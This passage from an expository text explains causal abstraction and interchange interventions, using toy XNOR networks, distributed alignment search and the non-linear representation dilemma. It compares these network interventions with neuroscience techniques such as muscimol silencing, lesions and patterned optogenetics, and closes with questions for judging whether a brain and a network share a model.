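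On the source input (1,0,0,0), the first pair of hidden units has activations (1,0). Suppose the experimenter copies these activations into a run on (0,0,0,0), where the pair would otherwise be at (0,0). Then *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so *Y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which stands for C = 0. The circuit also gives C = 0 when B1 is 0 and B2 is 1.

Causal abstraction requires this kind of agreement for every intervention that the mapping covers. There are two ways to get from an intervention on the network to a state of the circuit. One is to carry out the intervention, let the network run, and translate its final state into the circuit's terms. The other is to translate the intervention first, carry it out on the circuit, and let the circuit run. Both must lead to the same result. If L is the detailed system, H the high-level model, *i* an intervention on L, τ the translation of states and ω the translation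 of interventions, the condition is

τ(Run(L_*i*)) = Run(H_ω(*i*)).

The two translations must also cover every state of H and every intervention on H under consideration. Otherwise, H could contain variables or values that correspond to nothing in the system.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not specify where in the network a variable such as B1 is. Constructive abstraction adds that information. It divides the detailed system's variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for leftovers. Each high-level variable also has a rule for computing its value from the variables in its group. These groups and rules make up the mapping, and they determine both τ and ω. The XNOR circuit is a constructive abstraction of the small network.

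The definition lets a mapping leave some patterns untranslated. For example, no input of zeros and ones makes *h*1 and *h*2 both 1. If an experimenter forced them to (1,1), the rule "equal activations stand for 1" would count the first pair as the same. But *p* would be 2, and with a matching second pair the network would output 0.02, which is the answer for a mismatch. In practice, researchers avoid this problem by defining the mapping only on patterns that some input produces, which lie in the system's natural activity range. An interchange intervention always takes a group's activity from this range, but combining it with the rest of the base run may create a pattern that no input produces.

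### Decoding a variable that has no effect

Geiger, Harding and Icard contrast the circuit with another that gives the same answers. In this one,

D1 = XNOR(A1, A2), D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4)), C = D2.

D2 computes the whole answer from the four inputs, and C copies it. D1 records whether the two inputs in the first pair are the same, but nothing depends on D1. We call this the copying circuit and the original the comparing circuit.

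D1 equals B1 on all 16 possible inputs, so a decoder trained to read "the first pair is the same" from either circuit would be perfectly accurate, and further recordings would not reveal a difference between D1 and B1. An intervention does reveal one. On the input (0,0,0,0), setting B1 to 0 changes C from 1 to 0, while setting D1 to 0 leaves C at 1. D1 resembles the activity in the mouse motor cortex that predicted movement in Zatka-Haas and colleagues' recordings but could be silenced with little effect.

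Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the system gives the output that the high-level model predicts. With 16 base inputs and 16 source inputs, there are 256 interchange interventions on B1. The small network gives the predicted answer after all of them, so its IIA is 100%.

Suppose someone tests the copying circuit on the assumption that D1 carries B1. Swapping D1 never changes the output. The comparing circuit predicts no change when the base and source inputs agree on whether the first pair is the same, which happens in 128 of the 256 cases. The copying circuit therefore scores 50%, but it gets all of the other 128 cases wrong. An IIA of 50% is no evidence for the assumption here, and a score means little without the number of interventions that should have changed the output. If every source input is the same as its base input, IIA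 is ordinary accuracy on the task, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note.

IIA is also more lenient than the full condition because it checks only the output and averages over the interventions the experimenter sampled. A score for B1 alone, for instance, does not measure the effect of changing B1 and B2 together. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) makes this dependence on the choice of interventions explicit by defining an abstraction's error relative to a stated set of interventions and environments.

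### One model for a brain and a network

The published definition of causal abstraction relates one system to one model, but it can be applied twice to define sharing. A brain and a network share a high-level model H if H is a causal abstraction of the brain under one mapping and of the network under another. Both mappings must identify inputs and outputs in the same way, and H must have at least one variable between input and output.

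Take the two-step model of the monkey's eight-object task, in which an intermediate variable records whether the picture shows an animal. One mapping would say which activity in the monkey's brain stands for "animal", and the other would say which activations in the network do. Forcing both systems into these states while they process a picture of a car would be a pair of matched interventions, because both set the same variable of H to the same value. If *i* is the intervention on the brain, *k* the one on the network, and *j* the intervention on H to which both translate, the definition implies

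τ_brain(Run(Brain_*i*)) = Run(H_*j*) = τ_net(Run(Net_*k*)).

The two systems need not resemble each other in any other way. Two units in the network might carry the same variable as a million neurons in the brain, and the comparison does not require pairing neurons with units.

The requirement about inputs and outputs prevents researchers from relabeling one system's outputs. Otherwise, a system that answers "match" whenever the pairs fail to match could pass as one that performs the task correctly. The same picture must therefore give H the same input values for both systems. The monkey's choice of "elephant" and the network's highest score for "elephant" must also count as the same output, even though one is a movement and the other a number.

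Geiger, Harding and Icard stress that a precise claim about what a physical object computes has to start with a causal model of that object. To apply the definition to a brain, someone must therefore choose the model's variables, such as the firing rates of certain neurons in a certain interval. Loops between neurons can be unfolded in time, as with a recurrent network. The definition given here is deterministic, so it must also be changed to allow for noise. A monkey does not always make the same choice when it sees the same picture, so a test would have to compare how often the monkey makes each choice with how often H predicts it.

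Any real match will also be approximate, and the errors can add up. If the brain and the network each give H's predicted output for 90% of the same high-level interventions, they might agree with each other on only 80%. They might agree more often if they depart from H in the same way, which would suggest that some other model describes both systems better. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss the choice between a simpler model and a better-fitting one for a single network that follows the comparing circuit except on one input. A model that includes the exception would fit exactly, but the simpler circuit might still explain more, for instance if the larger system tends to correct the exceptional answer as an error.

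### Coarser and finer models

The least detailed model of the pairs task connects A1 to A4 directly to C. It has no intermediate variables, so one can test it only by changing the inputs. It abstracts any system that gives the right answers, including the comparing circuit, the copying circuit and a table that lists the answers to all 16 inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe that a model of this form can represent any input–output behaviour. Any two systems with the same behaviour therefore share such a model, as do the two pupils who both say that six times seven is 42, though one adds and the other remembers. To show more than matching behaviour, a shared high-level model needs at least one variable between input and output.

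An intermediate variable can still add almost no information about how a system works. For example, a model could have the inputs determine a variable called "answer", which C then copies. In the copying circuit, D2 carries this variable. In the small network, the whole second layer carries it, because replacing all four of those activations with the ones from a source input gives the source input's output. Any layer that all the information in a feedforward network must pass through also carries it. In a monkey, the neurons that command the eye or hand movement probably would too. A brain and a network that share only an "answer" variable have little more in common than their behaviour, so an informative model needs an intermediate variable that differs from both the input and the answer, as B1 does.

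At the other extreme, a complete description of a system is a model of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. A network could share a complete description with a monkey's brain only by copying the brain's neurons.

Between these extremes, a finer model is a stronger claim about a system. Suppose we drop B2 from the comparing circuit and let C depend directly on B1, A3 and A4. If the full circuit abstracts a system, so does this coarser model, but the converse does not hold. A system could judge the first pair and then look up the answer for each combination of B1, A3 and A4, without judging the second pair separately. The coarser model predicts the results of 256 interchange interventions on B1. The full circuit makes the same predictions, plus 256 for B2 and 4,096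 for changing B1 and B2 together with separate source inputs, and any of these additional predictions could be wrong.

So the claim that the brain and the network compute in the same way is incomplete until someone says which model they share. Both might decide whether a picture shows an animal before choosing among the eight objects, yet detect animals in quite different ways. A finding that they share this two-step model would not show whether they detect animals in the same way.

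A failed test supports an equally limited conclusion. If the comparing circuit fails as a model of a network, a coarser model or an entirely different one may still fit. The mapping may also be wrong, since the experimenter might have looked for B1 in the wrong units. A failed test therefore counts against the model and mapping together. To rule out the model itself, researchers must show that no permitted mapping works, which requires a way to search through mappings.

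### Searching for the mapping

Trained networks rarely dedicate separate units to separate variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

*h*1 = 0.94*x*1 − 0.34*x*2, *h*2 = 0.34*x*1 + 0.94*x*2.

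The network outputs "yes" if *h*1 + *h*2 exceeds 1.8. The sum is about 1.88 for the input (1,1) and at most 1.28 for the other inputs, so the network is always right.

Suppose we propose that *h*1 carries the first input and *h*2 the second. To test this, we run the network on (0,1) and replace *h*1 with its value from (1,1), which is 0.60. If *h*1 carried only the first input, both inputs would now count as 1 and the network would output "yes". But *h*2 is still 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "no". The proposed mapping fails because each input variable is spread across both units. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees recovers exactly *x*1 and *x*2. If we replace the first coordinate with its value from (1,1) and then rotate forward again, we get the activations for (1,1), and the network outputs "yes".

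Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, finds such rotations automatically. The researcher proposes a high-level model, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many rotated coordinates each variable may occupy. The computer runs the network on a base input and a source input and rotates the layer's activations in both runs. It swaps the coordinates assigned to a variable, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with what the high-level model predicts and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. Over many pairs of inputs, the rotation improves while the network's weights stay fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the same procedure in a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

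The team tried the method on a network with three hidden layers that had learned the pairs task with objects represented by random vectors. For the comparing circuit, the best rotation of the first hidden layer reached an IIA of 100%. The closest mapping that used unrotated units reached 73%, and a brute-force search over blocks of neighbouring units reached 60%. All these figures come from the data used to learn the rotation. In the third layer, no rotation did much better than the 50% expected by chance. A coarser model with only B1 scored up to 99% in the first layer, as expected if the full circuit is right. A rival model whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object stayed at around 50%. The team also tried to split the part of the activity that carried B1 to find the first object's identity, and again got about 50%. In that part of the activity, the network therefore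 seems to have stored the relation between the two objects but not the objects themselves.

They got a different result with BERT, a language model that they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences in each example differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 100%. But when the researchers used a second rotation to split the part of the activity matched to that variable, they recovered the identities of the two words with an IIA of up to 98%. Only this finer model showed that the activity largely stored the two words side by side rather than a judgement about them.

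### The trouble with unrestricted mappings

A rotation is only one way to recode a system's activity. The copying circuit shows what can happen when we allow others. Leave D1 as it is and call it B1. Then replace D2 with a new variable, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2):

| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The recoding gives each pair of old values its own pair of new ones, so it loses no information. In the new variables, B2 is always XNOR(A3, A4) and C is always XNOR(B1, B2), so the recoding turns the copying circuit into the comparing circuit.

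The new mapping also changes the result of the intervention test. To set the recoded B1 to 0 without disturbing B2, an experimenter has to hold D1 at 0 and make D2 equal 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. On the input (0,0,0,0), this sets D2 to 0, so C becomes 0 too. The effect goes entirely through D2, since D1 on its own still does nothing. Under this mapping, the copying circuit passes every test of whether it compares two judgements, even though most people would say that it does not really do so.

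The answer therefore depends on which mappings we allow. If D1 and D2 are the activations of two units and we allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, then this mapping is excluded because it uses XNOR, which is not a linear function of its inputs. For this reason, Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation of a model relative to a class of allowed mappings.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much depends on that class. If any one-to-one recoding of each layer is allowed, then under five assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, as far as interchange interventions can show. Two of the assumptions do most of the work. One is that different inputs always produce different patterns in each layer, so that a pattern identifies its input. The other is that for every possible answer, some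 pattern in the layer leads to it. An unrestricted mapping can then look up which inputs the swapped activity came from, work out what the algorithm would answer, and convert the result into a pattern that produces this answer. The mapping carries out the algorithm, and the network merely supplies the patterns. (The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it solves the task.)

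If the theorem applied to both brains and networks, any brain and any network that solved the same task would share every high-level model of it, and matched interventions would add no evidence beyond matched behaviour. The theorem may not apply exactly to brains, because a cortical area that discards some of the details of a picture violates the assumption that patterns identify inputs. This doesn't remove the problem, because Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that flexible mappings can succeed even when the assumptions fail.

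They repeated the pairs experiment with both rotations and nonlinear recodings learned by a reversible neural network. With rotations, IIA again fell sharply in the third layer. With the nonlinear recodings, it was nearly perfect in every layer for the comparing circuit, so it no longer appeared to show where the network computes B1 and B2. The most complex recodings reached over 80% even in a network with random weights. The researchers then tested language models on a task in which a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Their high-level model had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear recodings reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size they tried, although an untrained model cannot do the task.

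One reply is to allow only linear mappings. This has some independent support, because a later layer or brain area can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. In Sutter and colleagues' largest language model, the IIA of linear mappings also rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while nonlinear mappings scored well from the start. But some small recurrent networks store sequences in ways that no linear mapping captures, so this rule could miss variables that are there. It can also be too permissive. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found that rotations raised IIA even in random networks when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, presumably because so many units contain many accidental structures, but they found no such gain in small random networks. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

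For brains, the inter-animal standard of Thobani and colleagues suggests a less arbitrary restriction. If a researcher needs a much looser class of transformations to find B1 than to map one monkey's IT cortex onto another's, they have reason to doubt the result. However, Thobani and colleagues did not test their standard by intervention.

The alternative is to judge a mapping by whether it generalises. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a system can implement an algorithm even under a very complicated mapping, since an experimenter can use the mapping to control the system's output, but they deny that this always explains much. Suppose a child has done the pairs task with shapes and faces, and we think she uses the comparing circuit. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to do the task with arrows at once, and whatever carried "same face" in her brain should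 now carry "same direction". We could not predict this from a mapping that only lists past cases.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are also partly reassured by how hard the strange mappings were to learn in practice. They were hard to learn for one of Sutter and colleagues' algorithms, which stores the identity of the first object, and IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear recodings. But for the comparing circuit and the naming task, the learned mappings also worked on test sentences not used in the fitting. Holding back some inputs of the same kind is therefore too weak a test. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on completely different names from those used to learn it, IIA was low.

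Restricting the mappings and testing whether they generalise work best together. A researcher can choose the class of mappings in advance, use the same class for the brain and the network, and learn each mapping from one set of interventions. The researcher then keeps both mappings fixed and tries a new kind of intervention, such as using arrows in place of shapes, or changing B1 and B2 together after learning the mapping from changes to each alone. If the brain and the network still respond as the comparing circuit predicts, it is much harder to argue that the mappings themselves perform the computation.

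## When an intervention on a brain matches an intervention on a network

In the small network that compares two pairs, setting B1 meant overwriting two activations. Nobody can overwrite a firing rate that precisely. Before we can say that an electrode, a drug or a laser did to a brain what a change of numbers did to a network, the two interventions have to meet five conditions:

- Both change the same variable of the high-level model.
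- Both give that variable the same value.
- Both leave the system in a pattern of activity from its natural range.
- Both affect the output only through that variable.
- The outputs of the two systems translate into the same terms.

Part of this list comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose book *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines what counts as an intervention on one variable, X, for finding out whether it affects another, Y. For example, holding a fuel gauge's needle at "full" by hand is an intervention on the needle with respect to the engine if four things are true. The hand sets the needle's position. The fuel has no influence on that position while the hand holds the needle. The hand affects the engine only through the needle, if at all. Finally, whether someone holds the needle is unrelated to anything else that affects the engine. If people held the needle only after filling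 the tank, the engine would run whenever they held it, and the needle would look like a cause.

Sullivan (2016), in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, finds that Woodward's account captures what neuroscientists try to do when they alter a circuit and watch the animal. They usually meet its last requirement by choosing at random which trials to disturb, as Zatka-Haas and colleagues did when they silenced mouse cortex. A stroke may not meet it, because a failed artery can damage several areas together. Woodward's definition concerns a single system, though, and does not require X to take a value it would ever have had naturally. The conditions on natural activity and comparable outputs come from comparing two systems through a high-level model.

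### Silencing a face area and zeroing face units

Muscimol in face-selective cortex made monkeys worse at detecting faces. The apparent counterpart in a network is to find the units that respond more to faces than to other objects, set them to zero, and check whether the network also gets worse at detecting faces. Even if it gets worse by the same amount, the two interventions may still fail to match on every condition in the list.

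The first difficulty is identifying which variable each system carries. Face selectivity shows that a cell's activity correlates with the presence of faces. The cell might carry "there is a face", "there is an eye" or "there is a round outline with dark spots in it", and silencing it could impair face detection in any of these cases. The units in the network might carry a different one of these variables. Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception* that researchers have mostly studied how neurons encode a stimulus separately from how they inform a choice. Face selectivity is evidence about encoding. Pictures that distinguish the candidate variables, such as faces with the eyes covered, would help to identify the variable in each system before researchers silence any cells or units.

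The value that the intervention sets is just as uncertain. Suppose that cells in the face area fire 40 spikes per second for a face and 5 for anything else. Muscimol lowers the rate to 0, which no picture does. If the next stage of the brain signals a face whenever the rate exceeds 20, then 0 and 5 both count as "no face", and the drug has set the variable to "no face". But the next stage might instead distinguish faces from bodies by comparing the firing rates of two populations. For a picture of a car, both fire at 5, so the comparison favors neither. Silencing the face area leaves the body population firing more, so the next stage signals "body", although setting the variable to "no face" should not make a car register as a body. In the network, many face-selective units already output exactly 0 for a car, so zeroing them may well set the variable to "no face" even if silencing the face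 area does not.

Even in the network, setting every face unit to zero may create a combination of activations that no picture produces, because units that respond to eyes and skin are still active. The zeroing may also affect the output other than through the face variable. Some networks rescale each layer to keep its overall activity constant, so switching off some units increases the activity of the rest. In the brain, muscimol can diffuse into neighbouring tissue, and the loss of the silenced area's usual excitation can disturb the cells it connects to.

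The outputs are also hard to compare, because a network that has to choose between two answers always gives one, but a monkey can look away, respond late or stop working. A drop from 90% to 70% correct may mean that the monkey missed more faces or that it lost interest in the task, while the network can only miss more faces. Researchers need to compare the same choice on the same pictures and count missing responses separately.

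### What each technique does to a causal model

So far, an intervention has meant fixing a variable at a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also define two looser kinds. A soft intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a different function of its causes, so the variable still responds to them. An interventional, the most general kind, modifies the old mechanism, for instance by adding 3 to its output. We need all three kinds to describe the interventions neuroscientists perform.

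| Technique | Formal operation | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Fixes a part's activity at zero for good, while the mechanisms of other parts may change as the animal adapts | Whether the animal can do the task without the part |
| Inactivation | Fixes activity near zero for a time, or scales it down if the silencing is incomplete | Whether the task depends on the part in an otherwise unchanged brain |
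| Microstimulation | Adds activity to whichever neurons the current reaches | Whether more activity there shifts choices in the direction the model predicts |
| Patterned optogenetics | Drives chosen neurons towards a pattern recorded under another input | Whether that pattern carries the value the model assigns to it |
| Interchange intervention in a network | Replaces a group's activity with its exact activity under another input | Whether the group carries the variable |

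Microstimulation adds to activity that is already there, so the same current can have different results on different trials. If it adds 20 spikes per second, a cell that was firing at 5 goes to 25 and a cell that was firing at 40 goes to 60. Those two final rates may not represent the same value of any variable. A fair counterpart in the network would add a fixed amount to the activity of the corresponding units rather than overwrite it.

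Lesions and inactivation both remove a part, which tests whether the system needs it but rarely shows which value the part was carrying. In the small network for the pairs task, units *h*1 and *h*2 carry the judgement about the first pair, and zero activity in both stands for "same". If we silence them, the network treats every first pair as matching, so it answers correctly on the 8 inputs where the first pair does match and wrongly on the other 8. Silencing *h*3 and *h*4 instead also reduces accuracy to 50%. An experimenter who recorded only accuracy could not tell which judgement was missing, but could find out from a list of the inputs that produced errors.

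An animal could use the same comparing circuit with the opposite code, so that its neurons fire when a pair matches and stay quiet when it doesn't. Silencing the neurons for the first pair would then make the animal treat every first pair as different, and it would fail on exactly the 8 inputs that the silenced network gets right. Someone who compared these results would probably conclude that the animal and the network use different algorithms, even though they use the same one. To match the silencing of *h*1 and *h*2, the experimenter would have to make the animal's neurons fire.

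Silencing neurons is more informative when we know what their inactivity normally signals to the rest of the brain. Visual neurons are normally quiet when their part of the screen is empty, so when Zatka-Haas and colleagues made mice miss one of the two patterns by silencing visual cortex, they probably set a contrast variable close to zero.

### Inside and outside natural activity

If we record from three neurons during a task, we can plot each moment as a point, with one axis for each neuron's firing rate. The points will occupy only part of the space, because the neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit one another. This part is the natural activity range. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, call it the intrinsic manifold, and they argue that the meaning of an experiment depends on whether the intervention produces activity inside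 it.

Suppose an intervention moves the neurons from one natural pattern of activity to another. If the behaviour changes to the one that normally goes with the new pattern, these neurons contain what drives the behaviour, and the experimenter can look for a smaller group that does the same. If the behaviour doesn't change, either the activity merely accompanies it or the experimenter has to control more neurons to steer it.

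Outside the range, a lack of effect means much less. The area may be irrelevant, or its neurons may matter but the intervention may have missed the relevant patterns of activity. Jazayeri and Afraz cite work on the premotor cortex of mice, whose activity holds a planned movement until the animal makes it. Silencing a large part of this area on one side left the plan intact, because the other hemisphere could restore it. Silencing both sides disrupted the plan badly, even when the researchers allowed for the larger volume of tissue. Researchers who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that the area does not hold the plan.

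Strange effects can also mislead. In one study that Jazayeri and Afraz describe, researchers stimulated spots on the human retina about as wide as a single cone, one of the cells that detect colour. Ordinary light never does this. The volunteers reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen. Jazayeri and Afraz remark that if the science of colour vision had begun with such experiments, it might have missed the fact that colour depends on three types of cone.

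They ask that the neurons under study keep their usual relations to one another, but not that the intervention be natural in every respect. That would be impossible, because intervening on some neurons necessarily breaks their usual relation to the rest of the brain. Timing also matters, since a pattern that normally occurs at the end of a trial is out of place at the start. An unnatural intervention that controls behaviour selectively is still strong evidence, because the ways in which it was unnatural evidently made no difference. For example, Michael Long and Michale Fee cooled a songbird brain region called HVC, which slowed its activity to a pace it does not normally have. The song slowed down but otherwise kept its form, so HVC appears to set the tempo.

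An interchange intervention can also produce activity outside the natural range, because it combines activity from two runs. For example, if the natural patterns of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, then (1,0) and (0,1) are both natural patterns. Combining the first unit's value from (1,0) with the second unit's value from (0,1) gives (1,1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that some swap of this kind will leave the natural range unless the range is a box whose sides line up with the units. They also measured the effect in trained networks for three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations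 differ among themselves.

Whether this is harmful depends on how the next layer uses the difference. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues also built a small circuit in which the difference is harmful. Three units feed a score, and the circuit answers "A" if the score is above zero. Every natural A pattern activates the first or the second unit and leaves the third silent. The researchers took two class B patterns and added the average difference between the classes to each. Both then produced the answer "A", but one did so entirely through the third unit, which no natural pattern activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that they had found how the circuit normally produces "A". In an extended version of the circuit, the same altered pattern gives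 "A" in some contexts and an unrelated answer, "C", in others where natural activity would never lead to "C".

This is a serious problem for matched interventions, because a brain and a network could both give the predicted answer through pathways that neither ordinarily uses. Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy. When searching for the mapping, they penalise altered patterns that lie far from the average of the natural patterns in which the high-level variables have the intended values. In a simulated task, training on this penalty alone cut one measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and left interchange intervention accuracy above 99%. Mappings that stayed closer to natural activity also tended to work better on classes not used in the search, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in their performance. The researchers warn that a smaller distance reduces the risk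 of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate that risk.

A neuroscientist can use the same comparison, though not the penalty, by recording the area during stimulation and measuring how far its activity is from what the animal produces when the variable really has that value. Recording the next area downstream would be better still, because an unnatural pattern matters little if that area responds as it would to a natural one.

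### Sudden silencing and skills that survive a lesion

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, showed that the effects of silencing a brain region can be badly misleading. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a reward, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already found that rats could still perform the sequence after a lesion of motor cortex, even though those lesions were much larger than the region silenced in the new experiment. When the team injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance collapsed. They later destroyed the motor cortex of the rat that had received the weakest dose. Ten days later, with no practice in between, it pressed the lever as it had before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light in five other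 rats also disrupted the skill, though the same light did not make a resting rat move.

The songbird experiments show why. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five zebra finches, and the birds sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but they produced something like the babble of a young bird that has not yet learned its song. Muscimol injected a fraction of a millimetre above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so leakage into HVC does not explain the result. The researchers also recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds where this succeeded, HVC's spontaneous activity fell sharply and then recovered over several hours. By the second day the song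 was reliably back to normal, and so was the pattern of HVC activity during singing, apart from small differences.

In a computer model, Otchy and colleagues represented HVC as a chain of neurons that pass activity along and also receive excitation from Nif. When they removed that excitation, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, and the song slowed or broke off. When the model neurons could adjust their thresholds to restore their usual level of activity, the chain ran to the end again. Nif's input had kept HVC excitable, and the song did not depend on anything else that input carried.

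An intervention can satisfy Woodward's requirement, that it reach the output only through the variable of interest, when the variable is the firing of a group of neurons, yet violate it when the variable is what we think those neurons represent. The muscimol experiment is an example. If the variable is Nif's firing, the drug met the requirement, because it changed Nif's firing, which changed HVC, which changed the song. Nif's firing also affects the song in an intact bird. But if the experimenter takes the ruined song as evidence that Nif carries a high-level variable, such as "which syllable comes next", the drug violated the requirement, because it affected the song through a loss of general excitation, which bypasses any such variable.

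Jazayeri and Afraz distinguish off-target effects, where a technique directly changes something other than its target, from secondary effects, where the target changes something downstream. Otchy and colleagues use "off-target" for both. Lafferty and Britt (2020), in *Off-Target Influences of Arch-Mediated Axon Terminal Inhibition on Network Activity and Behavior*, report an effect of the first kind. A light-sensitive protein commonly used to silence the endings of nerve fibres reduced the signals that the fibres transmitted when active, but it also made them release more transmitter spontaneously. Silencing can also activate other cells. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers tagged the 6% of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active while mice were in a place they associated with cocaine. When the researchers silenced these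 cells, others that had been quiet became active and formed a different map of the same place, and the mice lost their preference for it.

Controls can rule out some of these routes. In *Multiscale chemogenetic dissection of fronto-temporal top-down regulation for object memory in primates*, the experimenters silenced part of the frontal cortex of macaques with a drug that acts on an artificial receptor. The drug did not affect the animals' memory before they had the receptor, and afterwards it did not impair their performance on a similar task that required no memory. Scans showed that activity had also fallen in several connected regions. The controls make it unlikely that the drug impaired memory without acting on the receptor, but they cannot show which of the affected regions mattered.

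Sullivan uses the work of Otchy and colleagues to argue that nobody can identify a technique's errors by examining the technique alone. Optogenetics acts within milliseconds on chosen cells, and its advocates have claimed that it can prove a circuit both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. In the rats, silencing motor cortex with light or with a drug suggested that the area was needed to perform the skill. Only the older and cruder method suggested otherwise, so accepting the majority result would have been a mistake. Sullivan draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Silencing the motor cortex was not a severe test of the hypothesis that it performs the skill, since the result would have been the same if the area merely supported other circuits that do. Comparing several techniques and looking at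 what happened downstream revealed this.

Lesion results can also be misleading, because an animal may recover by using a different method. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, said the discrepancy did not surprise him, since the brain operates on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

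Zeroing a network's units for a minute is the same operation as zeroing them permanently, because the remaining weights don't change. The result should resemble the first hour after a lesion in an animal. To imitate the third day after a lesion, a researcher would have to let the remaining units readjust their thresholds, as Otchy and colleagues did in their model of HVC, without retraining the network on the task. A study that compares an ordinary zeroed network with an animal that has recovered from surgery therefore tests two different interventions.

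### Putting a recorded pattern back

The biological experiments that most closely resemble an interchange intervention were done in mice. Experimenters used a microscope to watch many neurons at once, identified those active in one situation, and later shone light on the same cells while the mouse was in a different situation.

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson and colleagues (2020) studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and learned to lick for a reward at one spot. The team then stimulated a small number of the place cells that were active at that spot while the mouse was somewhere else. The mice tended to lick, as though they had reached the reward site. In the terms of causal abstraction, the corridor at the mouse's true position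 is the base input, the reward site is the source input, and the variable is where the mouse thinks it is.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick for moving stripes of one orientation and not to lick for another. They looked in the primary visual cortex for groups of neurons that fired together for the stripes and, within these groups, for cells that could activate the rest. Stimulating two such cells reactivated the whole group and improved the mice's performance. It could also produce the correct lick with no stripes on the screen. Stimulating cells that were not selective for the stripes made performance worse. Marshel and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, also had mice tell two orientations apart. Stimulating as few as about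 twenty cells that preferred one orientation recruited many others with the same preference. The resulting activity resembled the natural response to stripes of that orientation, and the mice responded as they would have to the real stripes.

These experiments meet the conditions of value and natural range much better than silencing does. The experimenters chose a value, "at the reward" or "vertical", and took the pattern for it from the animal's own activity. They activated only a few cells directly, but in the two visual experiments the brain's own connections activated the rest of the pattern. This probably kept the result closer to natural activity than forcing every cell would have, but it also meant that the experimenters did not set the whole pattern. When the screen is blank, there is also little activity to overwrite. A stricter interchange would impose "vertical" while the mouse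 was looking at horizontal stripes, and would also have to suppress the cells for "horizontal".

It is less clear which variable these experiments set. In the visual tasks, one orientation always means "lick", so activity that encodes "vertical" and activity that encodes "lick now" lead to the same response. Orientation is also nearly a copy of the input, which makes it an uninformative intermediate variable. Position, in the place-cell experiment, is further from the input because the mouse has to work out where it is. But the stimulated cells might encode "reward here" rather than position. One could check this by moving the reward and stimulating the cells for the old location, after confirming that they still fire there. If they encode position, the mouse should run on without licking.

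None of the three teams carried out a corresponding intervention on a task-trained network, so they tested only the brain side of the match. The network side would be comparatively easy to test. A researcher could train a recurrent network to run the same virtual corridor, find the activity that encodes position, and replace it with activity from the reward site.

### Four questions for judging a study

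No experiment on living tissue will perfectly meet all the conditions for a match. Four questions help us judge how much a study supports the claim that a brain and a network share a high-level model.

1. *Was an internal variable named and located in both systems?* "Face processing" is too vague, because it does not say what values the variable takes or what depends on it. "Whether a face is present" would do, if the researchers also say which neurons and which units carry it. The place-cell experiment meets this requirement fairly well for the mouse and not at all for a network.

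2. *Was the variable set to a chosen, natural value in both?* Silencing seldom qualifies, for the reasons that the opposite codes in the pairs task and the babbling finches make clear. Reactivating a recorded pattern comes closer, particularly if the researchers check that the activity it produces looks like the real thing.

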